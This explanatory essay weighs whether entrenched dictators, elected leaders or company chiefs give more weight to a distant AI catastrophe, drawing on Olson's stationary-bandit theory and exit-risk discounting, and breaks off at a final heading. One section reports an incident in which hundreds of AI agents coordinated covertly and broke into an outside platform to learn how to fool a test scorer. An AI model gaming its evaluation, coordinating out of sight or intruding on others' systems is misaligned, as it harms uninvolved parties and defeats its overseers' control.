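# Do secure rulers invest more in AI safety than elected governments and companies? Time horizons and AI catastrophe

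## What is a time horizon, and why might it matter for AI safety?

An actor's time horizon is how far into the future it considers its own gains and losses when making choices. A farmer who rents a field for one season has less reason to plant walnut trees on it than a farmer who owns it. Economists and political scientists similarly argue that dictators, presidents and chief executives should care more about what happens in later years if they expect to keep their positions for a long time.

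This reasoning also applies to artificial intelligence (AI). An AI catastrophe is death, destruction or loss of human control over AI systems on a national or global scale. Nobody knows whether or when one will happen, but the work to prevent it has to happen beforehand, and somebody has to pay for it.

One view is that leaders who expect to stay in power longest have the most reason to invest in AI safety, so a secure dictator is the most likely to do so. Safety research, testing and delay require money and sacrifice competitive advantage now. Their benefit is preventing a disaster years later, for which voters and shareholders rarely thank anyone. A president with three years left would make the sacrifice and leave most of the benefit to a successor. A chief executive who must meet quarterly profit targets has little more incentive to invest. A ruler who expects another twenty-five years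 in power expects to be there when the danger arrives, has a whole country to lose, and can release the money without a vote by a parliament or board. This reasoning builds on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a bandit who settles in a territory and taxes it will treat it better than one who plunders it and moves on.

The claim that democracy shortens leaders' time horizons has been around for some time. Tsur (2014), in *Government time preferences and national debt*, models public borrowing on the premise that democracy limits how long policymakers stay in office, and so gives them shorter horizons than ordinary market participants have. The claim that autocrats take a longer view is more contested. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* (2025) notes that some researchers still ask whether autocrats are better placed than democratic leaders to deal with this century's environmental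 problems.

### Discount rates and exit risk

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which an actor marks down a future gain or loss. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance for British officials who appraise public projects, sets the standard rate at 3.5% a year after inflation. This consists of 0.5% for impatience, 1% for the risk of unpredictable disasters, and 2% because people will probably be richer later, so an extra pound will mean less to them. For effects on health and life, the Treasury drops the 2%, leaving 1.5%, because an extra year of life does not lose its value when incomes rise. The choice of rate matters a good deal over long periods. A benefit worth £100 in thirty years counts as £36 today at 3.5% and £64 at 1.5%.

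*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the Treasury published in June 2026, recommended a discount rate of 3% for most projects but only 1.5% for measures against severe dangers to the whole of society, such as pandemic preparations, because their benefits come when the country is at its poorest. Protection against an AI catastrophe seems to fit that description, though the review's examples are pandemics and terrorism. The Treasury has since said that it will cut the standard rate to 3%, according to the website of the radio station WDEZ.

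These rates are for a society as a whole, so they don't account for the chance that the minister who approves a project will leave office before it produces benefits. Exit risk is the yearly probability that a leader or executive loses the position through death, election, coup or dismissal. CORE Econ's *Expected duration of the dictator or governing elite*, a mathematical supplement to an economics textbook, shows how to convert this risk into expected years left in office. A dictator's total exit risk is the yearly probability of falling for governing badly plus the yearly probability of falling for any other reason. If the total stays the same from year to year, the expected time left in office is one divided by that total, so an exit risk of 5% gives twenty years and one of 20% gives five. Expected time left differs from tenure, the number of years already served, because a ruler who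 has served thirty years may be close to death.

Exit risk works on a leader's calculations much as impatience does. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains why with the case of an animal that stores food. If a raider is equally likely to empty the store at any moment, the store's expected value to the animal falls exponentially with time. Put an office in place of the food, and the weight that a leader gives to a loss *t* years away is:

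weight = exp(−(discount rate + exit risk) × *t*)

A weight of 1 means the loss counts as much as one today, and a weight of 0 means it does not count at all. Suppose two leaders share an annual discount rate of 3%, but the secure leader has an annual exit risk of 5% and the insecure leader one of 20%. For a catastrophe ten years away, the secure leader's weight is exp(−0.8), or 45%, and the insecure leader's is exp(−2.3), or 10%, so the secure leader gives the loss about 4.5 times as much weight. For a catastrophe two years away, the weights are 85% and 63%, a ratio of only about 1.35.

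The formula simplifies by treating exit risk as constant, whereas an elected leader's risk is concentrated around election day. It also assumes that leaders know their own exit risk, and few can. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* also covers the case where the risk is unknown. Someone unsure of the risk should calculate the weight for each possible level, then average those weights by how likely each level is. Suppose a ruler thinks the yearly risk of losing power is as likely to be 2% as 20%. Leaving the discount rate aside, the weights on a loss ten years away are 82% and 14%, which average 48%. A known risk of 11%, halfway between the two, would give only 33%. At long delays, most of the average weight comes from the low-risk possibility, so a ruler who cannot tell how secure the regime is should plan somewhat more patiently than the average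 risk would suggest.

### Patience, personal stake and ability

Patience is only part of what the argument for the secure dictator needs. A simple way to see the rest is to ask how much a self-interested actor would pay for a measure that makes a catastrophe in year *t* less likely:

most it would pay = cut in probability × personal loss × weight

The weight is patience, as defined by the formula above. The personal loss is the actor's stake. The cut in probability depends on the actor's ability, meaning what it can get done with the money. These three factors are multiplied together, so a low value for one can offset a high value for another. If the insecure leader in the example had four and a half times as much to lose, both leaders would pay the same for protection against a loss ten years ahead. An actor with no means of making AI safer should pay nothing, however long its horizon.

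The formula for the weight fits AI least well in how it handles stake. Under the formula, a leader who has left office has nothing more to lose. That is reasonable for losses tied to the office, such as power, tax revenue and blame. But a disaster that kills people everywhere could also kill a former president and their grandchildren, so elected leaders have more reason to care about such a catastrophe than their exit risk implies.

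Dictators have a stake in AI that has little to do with the distant future. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that even dictators rely on other people to stay in power. AI systems could do those people's work more obediently, but they could also have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because a regime cannot threaten software or force a confession out of it. This is a prediction, and no regime has yet fallen this way. But a dictator who believed it would have reason to check the loyalty of AI systems even with only two years left to rule, since a disloyal system might end the reign next month. Heavy spending on such checks would therefore not necessarily reflect a long time horizon.

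Ability may be the most important of the three. Making AI safer takes researchers who know how to do it, access to the models, some power over the companies that build them, and subordinates who will report bad news. The ruler of a small country with no AI developers may expect to rule for decades and have a great deal to lose, yet be able to do very little about a system that a company trains abroad. *Algorithmic A-Legality* predicts that authoritarian governments will fail to align AI with their own values because the technology develops unpredictably. If that is right, elected governments face the same difficulty, because it comes from the technology rather than the type of government.

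### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lost control of some of its own models for days, despite having money, expertise and full access to them. During an internal test of hacking ability, its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, on OpenAI's premises for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Of these agents, 700 took part in the attack. They seem to have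 done so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this did not improve their scores, because the company's scorer did not run the check they were trying to get round. METR looked mostly at 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

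OpenAI was slow to notice that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted the company as a customer on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. It did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. By OpenAI's account, an internal team had seen some of the message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know that the board existed. These were failures of ability, and a longer time horizon among OpenAI's leaders would not obviously have prevented them.

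The July attack did limited damage, and the agents were pursuing a test score, so it may not have been close to a catastrophe. In a progress report the month before, METR (2026) had written that agents on hard tasks routinely deceived or overstepped, but that it knew of none taking egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The attack does not clearly contradict that. But *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved outsider's systems from start to finish on their own. Anthropic and Meta had also reported similar escapes within the previous month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators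 writing in a personal capacity, judged the attack far more severe than any other misalignment incident on public record, and was not sure that another warning would come before it was too late.

Loss of control is therefore no longer a worry only about the 2040s. This weakens the case for the secure dictator, because most politicians and executives also expect to be in their jobs next year. The secure leader in the example cares four and a half times as much as the insecure one about a disaster ten years away, but only about a third more about one two years away.

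### What counts as AI safety investment

An actor invests in AI safety when it uses money, computing power or staff, or accepts delay, to make an AI catastrophe less likely. This includes researching how to keep AI systems under control and testing them for dangerous abilities and behaviour, whether a company, an outside evaluator or a government institute does the work. Outside testing uses resources even when the evaluator charges nothing. METR took no payment for its investigation but used roughly $400,000 worth of access to AI models, which OpenAI provided. Governments can also contribute to shared knowledge. Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) wrote the International AI Safety Report with an advisory panel whose members include Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Joining a panel requires little of a government, so membership is weak evidence of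 how much it would give up for safety.

Delay is harder to see because it doesn't appear in a budget. After the break-in, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, postponed training runs for its most advanced systems and put more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning. For a company racing its rivals, postponing the training may well have been the biggest sacrifice. A delay counts only if safety is the reason for it, so a launch delayed by a chip shortage does not. Covino and colleagues propose that governments make some of this investment compulsory. Developers would have to make a documented case that a system is safe before high-stakes use, and the law would set a minimum amount of computing power for defensive research, with independent checks that companies use it for that purpose.

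Political censorship of chatbots does not count as AI safety here. A government that makes companies train their models to avoid mentioning a massacre or a leader's wealth is protecting itself from its citizens, and the training does not make the models less likely to escape human control. Some limits on what a chatbot will say do count, such as a refusal to help with a biological weapon, because the answer could contribute to mass death. Officials can describe both kinds of rule as "AI safety", and the same training methods can serve either. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems that enable authoritarianism, lists information control and "symbolic safeguards" among the features that such systems can strengthen, and finds the patterns under democratic governments too. In any country, then, a budget labeled "AI safety" is weak evidence of spending on safety.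 Counting political censorship as safety spending would make autocracies appear to invest heavily in AI safety, whether or not they fear a catastrophe.

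## Why would a secure dictator invest for the long run?

The best-known answer comes from *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993). Olson had read about a villager in southern Italy who thought monarchy was the best form of government because a king owns his country and, like the owner of a house, fixes the wiring. Olson disliked the conclusion but could not fault the reasoning. He eventually decided that the villager was right that a king has reason to maintain his country, but had overlooked how much the king would take from his subjects in taxes.

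### The bandit who settles down

Olson starts with a country that has no government. A band of fifty or a hundred people can keep the peace by agreement, because each family gets a noticeable share of the benefit. In a society of a million, someone who helps pay for order bears the whole cost of contributing but gets only about a millionth of the gain, so hardly anyone contributes. Roving bandits take what they find, so people stop producing things worth taking, and soon there is little left to steal.

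A bandit who can hold a territory can collect more over the years than he could by plundering. If he drives out his rivals and takes only part of each harvest, farmers have a reason to plant again. Olson calls such a ruler a stationary bandit and gives the example of Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed his subjects but also suppressed bandits and defeated the sizeable army of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to roving bandits.

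The settled bandit taxes his subjects, so he gains whenever they grow richer. Olson calls this an encompassing interest, a stake in a society large enough that the ruler gains noticeably when the whole society does. It gives him a selfish reason to pay for public goods such as roads, courts and public order, which benefit people whether or not they have paid. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

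A secure dictator still wants to take as much as he can from his subjects. Taxes discourage work and investment, so above some rate, raising them further brings in less money. Imagine a country that would produce 100 with no taxes, 88 with a tax of 20%, 67 with a tax of one third and 52 with a tax of 40%. The ruler would collect about 18, 22 and 21 at those three tax rates. A self-interested ruler would therefore choose one third, although his subjects would be much better off at 20%.

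### How much protection would he buy?

The tax rate also determines how much the ruler gains from a public good. If he takes one third of any rise in national income, a unit of spending that raises income by 6 brings him 2. He keeps funding less productive projects until the last unit of spending raises income by 3, which returns him exactly what he spent. He will turn down a project that raises income by only 2.9 per unit. Under Olson's reciprocal rule, a ruler stops when the last unit of spending raises national income by one divided by his share of the increase.

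The same arithmetic applies to preventing a loss. Suppose a flood wall costs 1 and removes a 1% chance of a flood that would destroy 250 of income. The wall averts an expected loss of 2.5, so the country should build it. The ruler would save only a third of that, or 0.83, so building the wall would leave him 0.17 worse off. This is true however patient he is, so he would refuse even if the flood season started tomorrow.

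A democratic majority gets a larger share of any gain in national income than an autocrat does, because its members earn wages and profits as well as controlling the taxes. In Olson's example, a majority earns three fifths of national income in the market and transfers another fifth to itself. Since it would receive four fifths of any gain, it would fund projects that raise national income by at least $1.25 per dollar spent, and it would get back $2 for each dollar spent on the flood wall. A majority also has more reason than an autocrat to keep taxes low. If it earned a third of national income and set the autocrat's tax rate of one third, the last $1 it collected would cut national income by $3 and cost its members $2.

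Olson admits that this comparison makes democracy look better than it is. A small party or a lobby may represent very few people, and he estimates that a typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity. By the reciprocal rule, such a lobby would keep pressing for favours until each dollar it won cost the country a hundred. *An Olsonian puzzle* finds that across 162 countries the more democratic ones had larger public sectors rather than smaller ones, though the extra money may pay for public goods as well as transfers.

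McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, proved the result about majorities formally. McGuire (2001), in *Failures in Governance*, restates their model with a single formula for the share of output that a ruling group receives:

share = *F* + (1 − *F*) × *t*

Here *F* is the fraction of market income that the group's own members earn, and *t* is the tax rate. An autocrat earns nothing in the market, so *F* is zero and his share is the tax rate. As *F* rises, the group chooses a lower tax rate and spends more on public goods. McGuire and Olson also proved that a majority with a large enough *F* takes no transfers. They call such a majority a "super-encompassing" interest, and it treats the minority as well as an ideal government would.

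The autocrat does have one cost advantage. He already collects more in taxes than he spends on public goods, so he pays for the next one with money he would otherwise have kept, and each extra unit of public spending costs him exactly 1. A society that taxes itself only to pay for public goods has to raise the tax rate for each new one, which discourages some production. In the imaginary country above, if the tax rate were 10%, the full cost of another unit would be about 1.6 by McGuire's equations. Even an ideal government would therefore reject some projects that return more than they cost, though it would still build the flood wall that the autocrat would not build.

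### One year in power or thirty

The argument so far assumes that the ruler expects to rule indefinitely. Olson next considers a ruler who only wants to get through the coming year. This ruler gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year. He also gains by repudiating his debts and printing money, since the inflation will come later. In the extreme case, he behaves like a roving bandit.

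Suppose the two leaders from the earlier example, with exit risks of 5% and 20% and a discount rate of 3%, can each seize a mill that would sell for 100 and pays 10 a year in tax. The secure leader values the future taxes at 10 divided by 0.08, or 125, so he leaves the mill alone. The insecure leader values them at 10 divided by 0.23, or about 43, so he seizes it.

An heir lengthens a ruler's time horizon further. If a king cares about his daughter's revenue as much as his own, the main threat to his long-term investments is the dynasty losing the throne, and his own death matters much less. Olson thinks this is why subjects could sincerely shout "long live the king", and why so many societies accepted hereditary rule even though the king's son was almost never the most talented candidate. War shortens the horizon, because a ruler who may soon lose a province has little reason to look after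 it, even if he expects to go on ruling elsewhere.

Dividing 1 by the ruler's share, and again by the weight he gives to a loss in the year it would occur, combines the reciprocal rule with the time horizon. The table gives the result for two autocrats and an elected leader. The autocrats each take a third of national income. The elected leader counts the gains and losses of Olson's majority, which has a four-fifths share, but only while in office.

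| When the loss would occur | Secure autocrat (5% exit risk) | Insecure autocrat (20% exit risk) | Elected leader (20% exit risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3 | 3 | 1.25 |
| In 2 years | 3.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| In 10 years | 6.7 | 30 | 12.5 |

*Expected loss that one unit of spending must avert before the leader will pay for it.*

On these figures, the elected leader is more willing than the secure dictator to pay for protection against a danger less than about six years away, and the dictator is more willing if the danger is further off. The exit risks are only illustrative, and a different pair would move that threshold. But the dictator has a smaller share, and his longer horizon takes some years to make up for it.

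The claim about time horizons has less theory behind it than the claim about the ruler's share. McGuire describes the autocrat in the 1996 model as having a dynasty that lasts for ever. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, extends the model and acknowledges that it has no explicit time dimension and that the ruler keeps power indefinitely without spending anything to do so. Skaperdas (2011), in *Proprietary Public Finance*, points out that McGuire and Olson therefore offered no formal argument that a stationary bandit is better than a roving one. He credits that argument to the economists Herschel Grossman and Suk Jae Noh, whose 1994 model makes the length of a reign depend on the ruler's policies. In their model, a ruler who taxes too much and spends too little on public goods makes a successful revolt more likely.

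The expected number of years in power may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Property Rights Under Administrator-Dictators* (Goldberg and Milchtaich, 2013) studies Massachusetts in the 1680s, when King James II put it under appointed rulers with no elected assembly. Joseph Dudley, a local man, governed for a few months in 1686. He helped run a planned bank that would lend paper money against farmland, and his council agreed to accept the notes for taxes. Sir Edmund Andros, a soldier sent from England, took over that December, expecting to stay a few years. He declared every land title in the colony invalid, and the bank collapsed before it could open.

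Years in office alone would predict the reverse. Goldberg and Milchtaich explain that Dudley could expect to remain a leading man in Massachusetts for life, whereas Andros knew he would almost certainly be gone after a fixed number of years. They show mathematically that a ruler whose expected time left never shrinks can find it worthwhile never to confiscate, even if that time is short, while a ruler with a deadline confiscates at once. He has no reason to hold back in his final year, so nobody will invest in the year before it. That removes his reason to hold back in that year too, and the same logic applies to each earlier year, back to the present.

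This is one case, and Dudley had a more immediate reason to protect the bank because he was also a director of it. Still, the distinction matters for modern dictators. An eighty-year-old ruler with no heir probably has a short time horizon, however loyal his guards are, as does a president in a final term.

### Olson's own doubts about dictators

Olson did not conclude that countries should want secure dictators, partly because a dictator cannot make a binding promise. He would like his subjects to believe that he will never seize their property, because they would then invest more and he could tax the proceeds. But no judge can hold him to that promise, since a ruler whom a judge could overrule would not be a dictator. Even if he is patient now, his subjects have to consider that he might fall ill, face a coup or lose his heir, and then start seizing what he can. For this reason, Olson calls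 his own model "somewhat too sanguine" about how economies do under dictators.

Succession causes trouble for a similar reason. Any person or body strong enough to impose a successor could also remove the present dictator, so he has good reason not to let one exist. When he dies, there may be nobody with the authority to choose the next ruler. Olson knew of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who had all respected their subjects' property and contracts. He writes that poor countries can grow extraordinarily fast under a strong dictator with good policies, but that the growth lasts only for "one or two dictators".

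Olson concedes that elected leaders may have even shorter horizons than the typical autocrat, and that democracies lose a good deal of efficiency as a result. But he argues that citizens' rights in a democracy outlast its leaders. The independent courts that make a president leave office on time also enforce thirty-year loans. People in secure democracies set up trusts for their great-grandchildren and foundations meant to last indefinitely, which they would hardly do if their rights depended on how far ahead the current leader planned. Olson also notes that capital often flees from dictatorships to stable democracies, even though returns there are modest.

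If a democracy can use courts and laws to make commitments that outlast its leaders, the state's time horizon depends on more than the president's. This is a problem for the case for the secure dictator, which compares only the patience of individual leaders. It is less clear whether such commitments extend to preparing for disasters. A property owner can sue when the government takes a house, but people who would die in a preventable disaster have no comparable right to enforce beforehand.

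### Patient rulers who hold their countries back

Olson assumes that a richer country is good for its ruler. Robinson (2001), in *When is a State Predatory?*, builds a model in which it can be dangerous. Roads, schools and other public investments raise output, but they also make it easier for people outside the ruling group to organise and take power. The rulers therefore invest only up to the point where:

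share × extra output = cost + (weight on the future × extra risk of losing power × value of keeping power)

Removing the term in brackets gives the reciprocal rule. That term means patience can have the opposite effect from the one Olson expected, because a ruler who cares more about the future has more to lose from being overthrown.

Suppose holding power is worth 40 a year. Discounted as before, that comes to 500 for the secure leader and about 174 for the insecure one. A rural road costs 1 and raises national income by 4, of which either leader would receive 1.33, a profit of 0.33. But the road also adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of a successful uprising, which reduces the expected value of holding power by 0.5 for the secure leader and 0.17 for the insecure one. The profit exceeds this loss only for the insecure leader, so only that leader builds the road.

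A larger share can backfire in the same way. It gives the ruling group more from each project, as Olson held, but it also makes power more worth protecting. Robinson finds that a larger share reliably improves policy only while the benefits of power are too small for outsiders to try to take it. Abundant natural resources worsen the problem because they raise the value of holding power without making public investment more productive. An educated workforce helps by making that investment more rewarding. He uses these differences to explain why governments in South Korea and Taiwan promoted development and many in Africa did not.

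In Robinson's basic model, investments last for only one period, which leaves out the usual reason for a patient ruler to invest more. He also sketches a version in which today's investment adds to tomorrow's capital. There, a patient ruler has one reason to invest more and another to invest less, and Robinson says it is an empirical question which is stronger.

In *A Theory of Developmental Dictatorship*, Park (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by following the population over generations. The dictator decides each year how much revenue to invest and how much to keep. Investment creates skilled jobs, parents educate their children to compete for them, and some educated children come to want democracy and join protests. In a poor country few people have much schooling, so the dictator can invest heavily at little risk. As the middle class grows, he cuts investment and focuses on staying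 in power. A dictator who looks further ahead sees this danger earlier, and his country ends up less developed than it would under a more short-sighted dictator.

Park finds the pattern in the Soviet Union, where Stalin's circle pushed industrialisation and later leaders turned to enriching themselves, and in South Korea under the dictator Park Chung-hee. The Korean case bears more directly on Olson's theory, because Park Chung-hee changed the constitution in 1972 to secure his long-term rule and his government then performed worse than before. However, one country's history can't isolate the effect of a longer horizon. The result in the model also depends on the middle class being a threat. Without that threat, an economy with profitable investments and a stable regime keeps growing.

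It is also plausible that growth makes a dictator safer, by giving him more money to buy off opponents and more people who want the regime to continue. His security and the country's wealth then reinforce each other, but only if he starts out secure enough. Suppose an investment programme would strengthen his position after five years. A ruler with a 5% yearly risk of losing power has a 77% chance of still being in office to benefit. At a yearly risk of 40%, he has an 8% chance, so he plunders, which leaves him with fewer resources to defend himself and shortens his reign further. Two rulers who are equally patient by temperament can therefore behave differently, with one investing and the other plundering, because one inherited a richer treasury. A ruler who is only moderately insecure might even invest more than is good for his subjects, because investment also helps to keep him in office.

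Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether secure dictators invest more. That depends on what investment does to their hold on power, and only evidence from actual rulers can show which effect is usually stronger.

### Spending that brings in no revenue

Olson, Robinson and Park were all writing about economic growth. Unlike spending on roads or schools, spending to prevent a disaster produces no income, so some of their conclusions apply to it better than others.

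The reciprocal rule also applies to spending that prevents losses. Avoiding the loss of a unit of tax revenue is worth as much to the ruler as gaining one, so a ruler with a one-third share still ignores two thirds of the benefit. But the rule is harder to apply to prevention. When he builds roads, he can eventually see from his tax receipts whether the last one was worth the money. If a flood wall has not yet held back a flood, his accounts look much the same whether it was essential or useless, so he has to rely on experts to estimate the risk and report their estimates honestly.

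A long horizon can matter more for prevention than for growth when the danger is distant. A road brings benefits within a year or two, so even an insecure ruler gets some of them. A secure ruler values a steady yearly return, such as the tax on the mill, about 2.9 times as much as an insecure ruler does, and values preventing a single loss ten years away 4.5 times as much. If the disaster is equally likely to strike in any year, protection also has a steady yearly value, and the ratio falls back to 2.9.

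The argument that development creates rivals applies less directly to disaster prevention, since a flood wall doesn't create an educated middle class that could challenge the ruler. If a disaster would bring the ruler down, Robinson's calculation reverses, and the desire to keep power becomes a reason to invest in prevention. In the earlier example, cutting the risk of overthrow by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth 0.5 to the secure leader and 0.17 to the insecure one, so the secure leader, who is more patient, has the stronger incentive. But some kinds of prevention need inspectors who can close a state factory, or scientists who can publicly contradict a minister. A dictator may see such people as a threat to his power even if they help the country, much as Robinson's rulers see roads.

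Prevention also does nothing for a ruler who needs money to stay in power. Growth gives him more to share among his supporters, while preventing a disaster gives him nothing extra to distribute. McGuire's 2015 paper finds that an autocrat may sometimes invest more in public capital than a less grasping government would, to make up for the damage his taxes do to the economy. That gives him a reason to build a power station but not to pay for safety tests, which don't replace the lost income.

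Olson's encompassing interest applies least well to dangers that cross borders, because the ruler has a large stake in his own country and none in any other. Suppose the country produces 5% of world output and its ruler takes a third of that. He would bear one sixtieth of a worldwide economic loss, so he would pay for a measure only if each dollar spent averted at least $60 of losses worldwide. For the democratic majority, with its four-fifths share, the threshold is $25. Both would leave most of the worthwhile protection to other countries, which have the same incentive to rely on others. These figures count only lost income, and a disaster that might kill the ruler or end his reign threatens him with far more than lost taxes.

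Some of Olson's worries about dictators matter less when the ruler funds precautions himself. A ruler who pays for a flood wall from his own treasury doesn't need his subjects to trust him with their savings. But if he wants private companies to spend their own money on long-term precautions, they do need to trust him, because a company that fears confiscation next year will not invest in preventing an accident ten years from now. Succession is a problem either way, because pumps need maintenance and monitoring stations need staff for decades, and a patient dictator cannot make his successor keep paying for them.

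## Who gives most weight to an AI catastrophe years away?

In this example, four people face the same possible catastrophe: a ruler who has held power for decades, an elected leader, the chief executive of a listed company, and an ordinary citizen aged 40. Each cares only about their own losses. The ruler has a yearly exit risk of 8% and the elected leader 25%, and both have a discount rate of 3%. The chief executive has an exit risk of 12% and a discount rate of 10%, since shareholders expect a high return on their money. The citizen has no office to lose, so their only exit risk is death, at 0.5% a year, and their discount rate is also 3%. The exponential formula gives these weights.

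| | Exit risk + discount rate | Loss 3 years away | 10 years away | 30 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenched ruler | 8% + 3% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Elected leader | 25% + 3% | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.0002 |
| Chief executive | 12% + 10% | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| Citizen aged 40 | 0.5% + 3% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

*Weight on a future loss.*

The entrenched ruler gives a loss three years away less than twice the weight that the elected leader does. At ten years he gives it more than five times the weight, and at thirty years about 160 times. But how much a leader will pay to prevent a loss depends on the weight itself rather than the ratio. At thirty years the ruler still counts only 4% of the loss, so even he has little selfish reason to pay. The difference between the two leaders' weights is largest for a danger five or six years away.

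The citizen cares about a loss ten years away almost as much as the ruler cares about one three years away.

### How long leaders and executives last

The best evidence on entrenched rulers comes from *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022), which covers 181 authoritarian leaders, excluding monarchs, who were in power between 1992 and 2019. Those who were at least 65 and had already ruled for twenty years ruled for a median of thirty years in total. If half of them lasted another ten years, their chance of leaving power was about 7% a year. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because some of them turned 65 well after their twentieth year in power and so had less than a decade left when they met both conditions.

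Few autocrats last that long. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist quoted on the blog Isegoria, says that over the past century about a third of autocrats lost power within roughly a year, and only a quarter stayed for more than eight. That implies an average exit risk of 17% a year, or about 40% in the first year and 14% in each year after it. *Political Life Cycles*, by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, theorizes that the risk falls because a new leader has to take support from anyone who offers it, but later replaces the supporters he distrusts. Those who remain can expect to keep their privileges for as long as he rules, so they defend him. The risk also depends on the type of regime. *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* (Treisman, 2014) finds that military and personalist dictatorships change leaders more often than monarchies and one-party states do.

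A ruler can also lower his exit risk by changing the rules. In *Render unto Caesar Just a Little Bit Longer*, Maboudi, Nadi and Eisenstadt (2021) examined some 3,400 national leaders from 1875 to 2015 and estimate that abolishing term limits cuts a leader's risk of removal by over 40%. That would reduce the autocrat's 14% risk to about 8%, the figure in the table. The true effect may be smaller, because leaders who can rewrite the constitution have already survived for some time and are fairly strong. The attempt is also risky. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite research by Kristin McKie, who found that about a third of leaders nearing the end of their final permitted term tried to get round the limit, and that about half of those failed.

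Elected leaders seem to leave office sooner than the 25% in the table implies. In Bueno de Mesquita's figures, nearly half left within about a year and virtually none stayed more than eight years. If "virtually none" means 5%, the average exit risk is 37% a year.

An annual turnover rate of 12% is about right for chief executives. Spencer Stuart (2026), an executive search firm, counted new chief executives at 59 companies in the S&P 500 share index in 2025 (12%) and at 168 in the broader S&P 1500 (11%). Company performance made little difference that year. The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025) reports a rate of 14% at the worst-performing quarter of S&P 500 companies and 12% at the rest, where it had been 7% in 2024. In Russell Reynolds Associates' *Global CEO Turnover Index*, chief executives who left in 2025 had served 7.1 years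 on average, down from 8.3 in 2021. That decline may have reversed, since Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Global CEO Turnover Index* (2026) reports longer tenures in the first quarter of 2026.

The next table repeats the calculation with these exit risks and adds the average autocrat. The discount rates and the citizen's risk of death are still assumptions.

| | Exit risk + discount rate | Loss 3 years away | 10 years away | 30 years away |
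|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenched ruler | 7% + 3% | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Average autocrat | 17% + 3% | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.002 |
| Elected leader | 37% + 3% | 0.30 | 0.02 | below 0.0001 |
| Chief executive | 12% + 10% | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| Citizen aged 40 | 0.5% + 3% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

*Weights recalculated from records of how long leaders and executives last.*

An entrenched ruler gives two and a half times as much weight as an elected leader to a catastrophe three years away, and twenty times as much to one ten years away. But the average autocrat is only about as patient as a chief executive. The argument for secure dictators therefore applies only to the few who survive long enough to become entrenched. A country that accepts a dictator in the hope of long-term planning will more often get one who loses power within a few years.

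The chief executive's ranking depends heavily on the assumed 10% discount rate. At the 3% used for everyone else, the chief executive's weight on a loss ten years away would be 0.22, well above the average autocrat's.

An average exit risk also misrepresents presidents with fixed terms. A newly inaugurated American president will almost certainly still be in office in three years, so a loss then has a weight of about 0.91, more than the entrenched ruler gives it. But the two-term limit will have removed that president within ten years, so a loss ten years away has a weight of zero. Halfway through the second term, a loss three years away also has a weight of zero. A president's willingness to pay for safety could therefore change a good deal within one term, even if the danger does not.

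### Voters outlast their leaders

The citizen's weights matter because an elected leader does not act only on private interest. Leaders who want votes have to offer something voters want, and a voter of 40 has decades to live. Suppose an elected leader's decisions reflect a mixture of the leader's own career interests and the interests of voters like this one. By the second table, voters' interests would need to make up almost three quarters of the mixture for the leader to match the entrenched ruler's concern about a loss three years away, and about half for a loss ten years away. For a loss thirty years away, about a seventh would be enough, because the ruler himself cares so little about it.

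Older voters care less about the distant future, but even a 70-year-old can give it more weight than an entrenched ruler does. If the yearly risk of death is 0.2% at age 40 and doubles every eight years, roughly as in rich countries, a 70-year-old voter would give a loss ten years away a weight of 0.48, compared with the entrenched ruler's 0.37.

So the comparison between dictators and elected leaders depends on how much voters' patience affects policy. Their patience has no effect if they do not know about a danger or give a leader no credit for preventing it. A dictator's subjects are as patient as voters, and he also has some reason to consider them, because they may revolt. Popular revolts ended 24% of reigns among the long-serving leaders whom Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied. But fear of revolt gives a dictator little reason to prevent a disaster ten years away, since people rarely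 revolt over something that has not happened yet.

### When leaving office is no escape

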